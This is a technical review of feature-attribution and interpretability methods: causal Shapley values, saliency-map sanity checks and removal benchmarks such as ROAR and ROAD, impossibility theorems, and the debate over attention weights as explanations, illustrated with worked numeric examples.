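The main example is a patient who ate breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. In this model, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast does not affect who has it. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% after 20 grams of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 grams and less than 0.1% after 100 grams, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates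 a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

The proposed remedy, causal context Shapley values, changes how the other features enter the calculation. To judge carbohydrates in the context of glucose, the method treats the glucose level as set by hand instead of observed. A level set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast no longer changes the probability of disease, and carbohydrates receive an importance of zero. Glucose is still judged with breakfast taken into account, so the information about breakfast counts towards the importance of glucose.

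Suppression can reverse the sign of a real risk factor's attribution score. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes but also directly affects glucose and average blood sugar. A high index had a negative ordinary Shapley value but a positive causal one.

The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and for most datasets nobody has one. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and it doesn't apply directly to images, because a given pixel can show something different in every picture. The formula describes how the features relate to the target, without reference to any particular trained network, so it helps with discovery more than with debugging a model that a hospital already uses.

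### The call for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues see the dispute over suppressors as part of a wider problem, which is that researchers usually invent an attribution algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so whatever it produces is treated as the features' importance. Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what a particular group of users needs to know and state this as a mathematical problem. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it theoretically and test it on data with a known answer, before considering qualities such as robustness.

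They cite work on algorithmic recourse as a good example. A person whose loan application was rejected wants to know the smallest change in their circumstances that would lead to approval. Formalizing this problem let researchers prove, before anyone had to rely on the answers, that solving it generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships between the variables, which observational data cannot provide.

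As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, no formal proof can establish that a definition of feature importance matches what users want. For example, they treat statistical association with the target as necessary for a feature to count as important, but on the XOR images this criterion would exclude every pixel that their group's benchmark marks as correct.

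## Saliency maps of image classifiers: randomisation, deletion and retraining

Unlike the tetromino images, ordinary photographs do not come with a list of the pixels that a classifier's decision depends on. Attribution methods also often disagree. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

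Researchers therefore use randomisation and removal tests, which do not require knowing the correct saliency map. Removing pixels can show whether a classifier depends on them, but only if the removal does not disrupt the classifier in other ways.

### Randomising the network

The best-known randomisation test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It works as follows:

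1. Compute the attribution map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. A second test instead trains a network on shuffled labels. The network has to memorise the label of each training image, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how images relate to their labels.

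Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes backwards through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

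For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if the comparison kept the signs of the scores, but stayed high if it ignored them. In the unsigned maps, the bird in the picture was still visible after several randomisation steps.

For example, suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1), and two unrelated networks have the gradients (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and (−0.6, 0.2, −0.7, 0.9). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.7, 0.9). If the signs are ignored, these maps have a correlation of 0.95 because both are zero on the black background, so the outline that a viewer recognises comes from the image. With signs, the correlation is −0.99 in this case and averages zero over many random gradients.

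Some maps also resembled the output of a plain edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. In a network with one layer of small filters followed by ReLUs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The same ones are active throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge. The map therefore shows edges even when the filters are random.

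A map can pass the test without being correct. The gradient of a linear model passes, for example, even though it may be largest for suppressors.

### Disputes over the similarity score

Many later papers used the randomisation test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that this is a mistake. Several of them had invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which ranks poorly on the test.

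Their first objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common score for comparing images. For two maps *A* and *B*, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random numbers every time, the covariance would be about zero and the method would get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may come from the noise and not from sensitivity to the weights.

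The second objection is that randomisation changes the network less than expected. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16, an older image classifier. When they randomised only the layers above layer 12, lake surfaces and grass remained irrelevant in the relevance maps.

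Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Skip connections in ResNet-34 also copy activations past each block of layers. After the researchers randomised one late layer, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, and the relevance map hardly changed, as should be the case for a faithful map.

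Removal tests also gave a different ranking. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradients and integrated gradients.

The outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in one image and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. The trained networks' maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

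Binder and colleagues accept the original idea that a map should change when the model does. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect on the map, not to choose between two methods that both pass.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common removal test deletes pixels in the order of their attributed importance and tracks the probability of the class. Its counterpart, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, summarise each curve by its average height:

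$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\text{image without its top } k \text{ pixels}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\text{only the top } k \text{ pixels})$$

A good map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls quickly, and a high insertion score, because it rises quickly.

For example, take a picture of a dog with four patches: head, body, grass and sky. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 whenever the head is visible, 0.6 if only the body is, and 0.1 if neither is. Three maps rank the patches differently:

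| Order of importance | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion score | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass, sky | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.900 |
| grass, head, body, sky | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.700 |
| head, grass, sky, body | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.900 |

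The first map does best on both scores, but the order of the other two depends on the score used. Ranking the body last doesn't hurt the last map's insertion score, because the head alone is enough for the model, but it makes the deletion score much worse, because the body keeps the probability at 0.6 until the final step. Both scores depend only on the order of the patches, so a map could exaggerate the importance of every patch without changing either score.

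A removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, grey or the matching pixel from a blurred copy of the image. A photograph full of black patches is unlike the training data, so the model may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. This shows that most of the information about the class was still in the pictures, although the original network could not use it.

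### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels from every training and test image and trained new networks from scratch. The further accuracy falls, the better the method scores. With 18 attribution methods, three image collections and five networks for each condition, this took a great deal of computing. These are the accuracies in percent after removing 90% of the pixels:

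| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet (objects) | Food 101 (dishes) | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

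The three basic methods did worse than random numbers, but SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients themselves.

The basic methods did poorly partly because the ranking placed strongly negative scores at the bottom, so pixels with strong evidence against a class were removed last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the basic methods slightly outperformed random removal. In the randomisation test, however, integrated gradients had looked better when the scores kept their signs.

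Unlike deletion, ROAR trains a new network on the remaining pixels. The new network's accuracy shows whether the removed pixels held information about the class that the remaining ones lack, but it doesn't show whether the original network used them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the one that produced the map. They also point out that if two regions hold the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

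Their own check on artificial data illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the class depends on whether *z* is positive, $\eta$ is a much stronger distractor, and **a** is nonzero only for the first four features. The worst possible ranking, according to the paper, puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, which Hooker and colleagues regard as a false alarm. With retraining, it did not fall until the four informative features began to disappear.

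But the twelve features are suppressors, which a least-squares model uses to cancel the distractor in the other four. The deletion test without retraining correctly showed that the trained model depended on them. Retraining hid this dependence because a new model can cancel the distractor by combining the four remaining features, which contain it in different proportions. ROAR can still detect a suppressor that no other feature can replace, such as age in the blood pressure example, where accuracy falls even after retraining.

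### What the shape of the removed region gives away

*ROAR* leaves a hole where it removes pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shape of this hole can reveal the class. Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map marks the object, so the benchmark blacks it out. The retrained network then uses the position of the hole and remains 100% accurate, which gives the perfect map the worst possible score.

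They describe the leak with mutual information *I*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For the class *C*, the mask *M* and the altered image *x′*,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x').$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the benchmark is meant to measure. In the left-right example, this is 0 bits. The mask provides 1 bit, and if the hole is visible, the last term is 0 because the mask adds no information beyond the altered image, so the total is 1 bit. If the hole were filled so well that no one could locate it, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

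Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. It also made the ranking of methods more consistent, whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. They found that retraining then made little difference, and skipping it saved up to 99% of the computation.

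Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that affects both benchmarks. They compared two ways of removing pixels at random from pictures of 200 bird species, followed by retraining:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

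Neither removing scattered pixels nor removing a large rectangle uses the model, but the rectangle looks like an excellent attribution method. Scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to reconstruct what is missing, whereas a large rectangle can hide a whole bird. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad may succeed for a similar reason, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

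Song and colleagues next blurred existing maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby. Although blurring cannot add information about the model, the Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The second method improved them in 74 and 76. Many of the differences were small. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

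Some of these gains could be genuine, because averaging neighbouring scores in a noisy map may give a better estimate of which region matters, even though it adds no information. This can't explain the result for the rectangle, which contains no information about the model.

More seriously, the same paper proves that ROAR can reward a map for agreeing with the data over being faithful to the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. Some networks rely on the first pixel and others, wrongly, on the second. For the networks that rely on the second pixel, a faithful map marks that pixel. ROAR then removes it, but the label can still be read from the first pixel, so the map scores badly. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score, even though it doesn't depend on the network. Song and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses these benchmarks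 also report how blurry the maps are.

### Training a map on its own metric

Deletion and insertion scores are still widely used, and some researchers now optimise them directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network, the explainer, to produce maps that score well for a fixed classifier. A score depends on the order of the pixels, which changes abruptly when two pixels swap places, so gradient descent can't train the explainer on it directly. Schinagl and colleagues therefore replace the strict order with a soft one, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks.

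The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and lets them exchange information through attention. The table gives average scores on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with black, grey and blurred replacements combined:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 |
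| Trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| Trained explainer, adjusted to each picture in three steps | 0.122 | 0.649 |

The explainer was trained to do well on these measures, so its better scores are weak evidence that it is more faithful. Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on other metrics, but most of these mask parts of the image too. They group pixels into regions during training because an explainer that ranked single pixels could exploit fine artefacts that the classifier is vulnerable to. A low deletion score can therefore reflect a weakness of the classifier rather than the evidence it normally uses.

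The maps' close fit to object outlines is not evidence of faithfulness either, because the explainer is built on a large pretrained vision network that may have supplied the outlines. Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxies with known shortcomings, including sensitivity to the replacement image.

The size of the removed pieces also matters. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) delete whole regions because they consider pixel-by-pixel deletion unsuitable for coarse maps like those of Grad-CAM. They conclude that no single metric is neutral across families of methods.

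### A case study with breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how such choices affect a medical application. They used 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts from a public challenge, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, with no patient in more than one group.

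The classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It classified 57% of test scans correctly, and its AUROC for separating malignant scans from the rest was 0.81.

The study compared seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the transformer's attention weights, which rollout combines across layers. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR also use the gradient of a class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients before combining them with activations, whereas HiResCAM multiplies the two cell by cell.

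The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways. Two used extreme values far outside the normal range, one black and one white. Another used the darkest value in the scan. The last, attention masking, leaves the pixels alone and blocks the patch inside the transformer so that it takes no part in the computation. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
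|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order does about as well as any method. If the classifier gave the same output for every scan, its average confidence over the three classes would be 0.333. All the scores in the first column are close to this, which suggests that the classifier starts giving nearly the same output for every scan soon after the first black patches appear, wherever they are. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beats the random order.

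Poolpol and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the top two places in every column, followed by Grad-SAM and then HiResCAM. The top two swap order, but the differences between them are tiny and their confidence intervals overlap. The replacement mainly affects whether the test can distinguish a method from chance.

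The choice of class made a larger difference. A gradient-based map explains the score of one class, such as "malignant", while a plain attention map is the same for all three. To compare them on equal terms, the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over the classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another. These are the deletion scores with attention masking:

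| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM easily outperforms last-layer attention when it explains a particular class, but does much worse than last-layer attention after averaging. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from being given a class to explain. Some of the drop may instead come from the averaging procedure, which the researchers describe as simple but not necessarily the best option.

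Other choices also changed the ranking of the top methods. Gradient attention rollout was slightly better than Grad-CAM when only the first 30% of the removal counted (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM was slightly better at insertion (0.637 against 0.621). The study lists the size of the removed pieces among the choices that affect the results, but did not vary it.

In the paper's malignant example, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although their deletion scores differed considerably. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had similar scores but produced visibly different maps for a scan without a lesion. Poolpol and colleagues recommend testing maps quantitatively before interpreting them clinically, using attention masking to remove patches in transformers, and comparing class-specific methods separately from the rest. They caution that they studied one task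 and one architecture, so the ranking may not carry over to stronger models.

### What complete and linear methods cannot establish

Better tests would not remove every limit on what an attribution map can tell its user. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for a large group of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average over several baselines).
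- The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is mildly rich, which roughly means that a model can bend between the baseline and the input.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two premises. The conclusion is that, without strong further assumptions about the training algorithm or the data, one can't assume that the scores are better than random guessing for predicting how the output would change if a feature changed.

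For example, consider two models with a single feature *x*, whose baseline value is 0 and input value is 1. The first model outputs *x*. The second model's output rises steeply from 0 at *x* = 0 to 2 at *x* = 0.5, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between baseline and input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. Yet increasing *x* slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

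Any rule that predicts the direction from the score gives the same answer for both models, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding such functions together doesn't change the individual scores. A feature can also score zero even though the model responds to every small change near the input. This happens if the output rises to 1 halfway to the input and returns to 0 at the input.

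The theorem applies to algorithmic recourse and the search for shortcuts such as watermarks, two common uses of attribution. For models too simple to meet the third premise, the paper proves the weaker result that these methods still give wrong answers with significant probability.

Some uses of attribution remain valid under the theorem. Integrated gradients still correctly describe how the total change from the baseline is divided along a path. The ordinary gradient, which is not complete, by definition gives the right direction for a sufficiently small change. Further assumptions can also help. For example, if the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's integrated-gradients score by its distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. A user with access to the model can also change the feature and observe the output.

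The proof compares worst cases, so it does not show that maps of typical trained networks are uninformative. It does mean that someone who uses a SHAP score to predict the effect of a change needs a separate reason to trust the prediction. A good deletion score does not provide one, because in the example resetting the feature to its baseline lowers both models' outputs by 1, even though the models respond in opposite directions to a small change.

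*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring the group as a whole. For a product such as $x_1x_2$, the pair would get one score, with no need to divide the credit between the two features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across trained models and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking places one of every two features above the other, not that the scores add up. Suppose two features are near-copies, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must differ between the models, while a stable one must be the same for both. Averaging the scores over many retrained models produces a tie, which is stable but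 doesn't show which feature a particular model uses.

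## Attention weights over words, and the arithmetic of attention pooling

Saliency maps require a separate calculation after the network has made its prediction. Some networks, however, compute a number between 0 and 1 for every word while making the prediction. These attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, and people often present them as one. For instance, *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) states that its attention layer emphasises the most informative words and improves interpretability.

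Researchers have disputed such claims since 2019. Much of the dispute becomes clearer once one works out how a weighted average changes when an item is removed.

### What a word adds to a weighted average

A classifier of this kind first turns each word *k* into a vector $h_k$. The attention layer gives each vector a raw score $u_k$, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the vectors:

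$$a_k = \frac{\exp(u_k)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention weight of word *k*. The weights are positive and sum to one. This operation is called attention pooling, and it can merge patches of a tissue slide or layers of a network as well as words. A linear output layer with the weight vector *w* then computes $L = w^\top z$. If $s_k = w^\top h_k$ is the output the model would give if word *k* received all the attention, then

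$$L = \sum_k a_k s_k.$$

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call $s_k$ the polarity score because its sign shows whether the word counts as praise or criticism in a review classifier.

Word *k* contributes $a_k s_k$ to the output. To remove the word, one can set its weight to zero and rescale the other weights so that they again sum to one. The output becomes $(L - a_k s_k)/(1 - a_k)$. Subtracting this from the original output gives the removal effect:

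$$L - \frac{L - a_k s_k}{1 - a_k} = \frac{a_k\,(s_k - L)}{1 - a_k}$$

If three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0.5, 2 and −4, the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5.

| Word | Attention weight | Score | Contribution | Output without the word | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
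| 3 | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight word 1, but removing that word leaves the output unchanged because its score equals the average. If a positive output means a positive review, removing word 2 reverses the decision. Word 3 has the smallest weight and counts against the decision, which the heatmap cannot show because attention weights have no sign.

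A word's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. Word 1 contributes 0.3, but removing it shifts its weight to the other two words, whose average is also 0.5, so the output doesn't change. A word with a score of zero contributes nothing, but it lowers the weights of the other words, so removing it moves the output further from zero.

The example assumes that the output is linear in *z*. If a sigmoid then turns the output into a probability, removing a word still moves the result in the same direction, but by a different amount. The example also assumes that the vectors and raw scores of the remaining words don't depend on the removed one. This assumption fails when the network processes the whole sentence before computing $h_k$, because deleting a word from the text then changes the vectors of all the others.

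### How training sets the weights

The term $a_k(s_k - L)$ also determines how attention changes during training, because it is the rate at which the output changes as the raw score $u_k$ increases. Gradient descent therefore shifts attention towards words with above-average scores when the training text is positive, and away from them when it is negative. Sun and Lu derive this for text classifiers, and *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) proves the same form for softmax attention in transformers. In the example, this term is zero for word 1 at that moment, even though the word holds 60% of the attention.

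Attention can only learn from differences between the scores. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) tested this by freezing every randomly initialised part of a network except the attention layer. The resulting attention weights poorly matched those of a normally trained network. The paper concludes that a model can learn which words matter for the output without attention, but cannot learn attention without first learning which words matter.

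Sun and Lu found that training usually gave higher raw attention scores to words occurring mainly in positive or mainly in negative texts than to neutral words. The result depended on a constant λ by which the model divides all raw scores. With λ = 10, a classifier of sentences from film reviews followed this pattern and was 82.2% accurate. With λ = 100, positive words received lower attention scores than neutral ones, but accuracy was still 81.2%. A large λ makes all attention weights nearly equal, so the classifier averages the polarity scores, which remain informative.

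Even a word that matters little can receive a large weight, because the weights must sum to one. Sun and Lu found that every word in the text "is this progress" had a negative raw score. "Progress" had the highest score and so received the largest weight.

Weights can also be more even than they look in a heatmap. In the paper on game reviews, each raw score lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as large as another. In a review of 100 words, the top word can receive at most 7% of the attention, but it would still stand out in a heatmap whose colours are scaled to the top word.

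### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested networks for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most used a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, so each $h_k$ can hold information about every word.

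For the first requirement, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word from the input changes the output. The table shows some of their average rank correlations (Kendall's τ), where 1 means that two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The averaging encoder processes each word separately.

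| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The high values in the last column arise partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. With an averaging encoder, word *k* then affects the output only through $a_k h_k$, so its gradient contains $a_k$ as a factor. With a BiLSTM, changing one word also changes all the other vectors, which weakens this link. The low correlations therefore show that a weight on $h_k$ is not a weight on word *k*.

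On almost every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace note that many irrelevant words can lower a rank correlation, but such noise alone is unlikely to explain attention's weaker agreement. They don't treat either gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth.

For the second requirement, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the vectors. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste", while the alternative highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases.

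The three-word example also has such alternatives. The weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.75, 0.25) both give an output of 0.5, although no word has a nonzero weight in both. For a text of *n* words, the weights only need to sum to one and produce the right average, which gives two equations for *n* unknowns. The average film review in these tests had 179 words, and therefore 179 unknowns.

Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction are harder to find when a few words have extreme scores. Shuffling the weights considerably changed the predictions for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their hospital summaries clearly indicated the disease.

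The experiment shows that different sets of attention weights can produce the same prediction, so one can't conclude from a heatmap that the model made its prediction because it attended to the highlighted words. It doesn't show that the actual weights had no effect. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

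### Removing attended items

In the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, rather than the original words. They set weights to zero and, as in the removal formula, rescaled the rest, because otherwise the pooled vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on a five- or ten-level scale.

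In networks that pool sentences, Serrano and Smith removed either the sentence with the largest weight or a random one. Removing the top sentence usually affected the output more. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, although most texts had only a handful of sentences. In another 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the class but removing the random one did not. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

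They next removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient with respect to that weight, which is $s_k$ in the three-word example. In the attention ranking, word 1 comes first, but removing it has no effect, so word 2 must also be removed before the decision changes. In the gradient ranking, word 2 comes first, so one removal is enough.

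In every trained network with an encoder, following the gradient ranking changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as following the attention ranking did. The attention ranking usually beat a random order, so the weights hold some information about importance, though Serrano and Smith call them noisy predictors of it.

The number of items that had to be removed to change the decision depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, it was often most of the items and sometimes nearly all of them. With encoders that combine only neighbouring words, it was much smaller. With no encoder, it was smaller still, and ranking the items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

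The removal formula explains this pattern. If a recurrent encoder copies the gist of the text into every $h_k$, all the scores $s_k$ are close to *L*. Every removal effect is then close to zero, and almost any weights give the same output. The networks that pool words directly, without the recurrent encoder, were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate.

### The reply: uniform weights, borrowed weights and trained adversaries

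Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. In that search, the weights can vary freely for each text, whereas in a real network one trained component computes them for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several other tests and applied them to binary BiLSTM classifiers.

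The simplest test was to train a network whose attention weights were always equal. Replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for types of anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews. For the other three datasets, it fell by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that datasets where attention is unnecessary are poor test cases. As with ROAR, however, the retrained network differs from the original, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the original depended on its attention weights.

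They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between these networks, even though the training wasn't designed to make them differ. Finding very different alternative weights for these patients' texts is therefore less surprising than it seems.

Another test gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. Its F1 scores show how useful the borrowed weights were:

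| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

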